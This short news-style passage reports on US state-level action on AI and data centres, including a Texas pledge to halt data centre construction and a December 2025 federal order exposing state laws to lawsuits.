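States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. In Texas, Hinojosa has promised to halt data centre construction. States can pass laws without Trump's signature, although his December 2025 order exposes them to lawsuits and the loss of some federal money.
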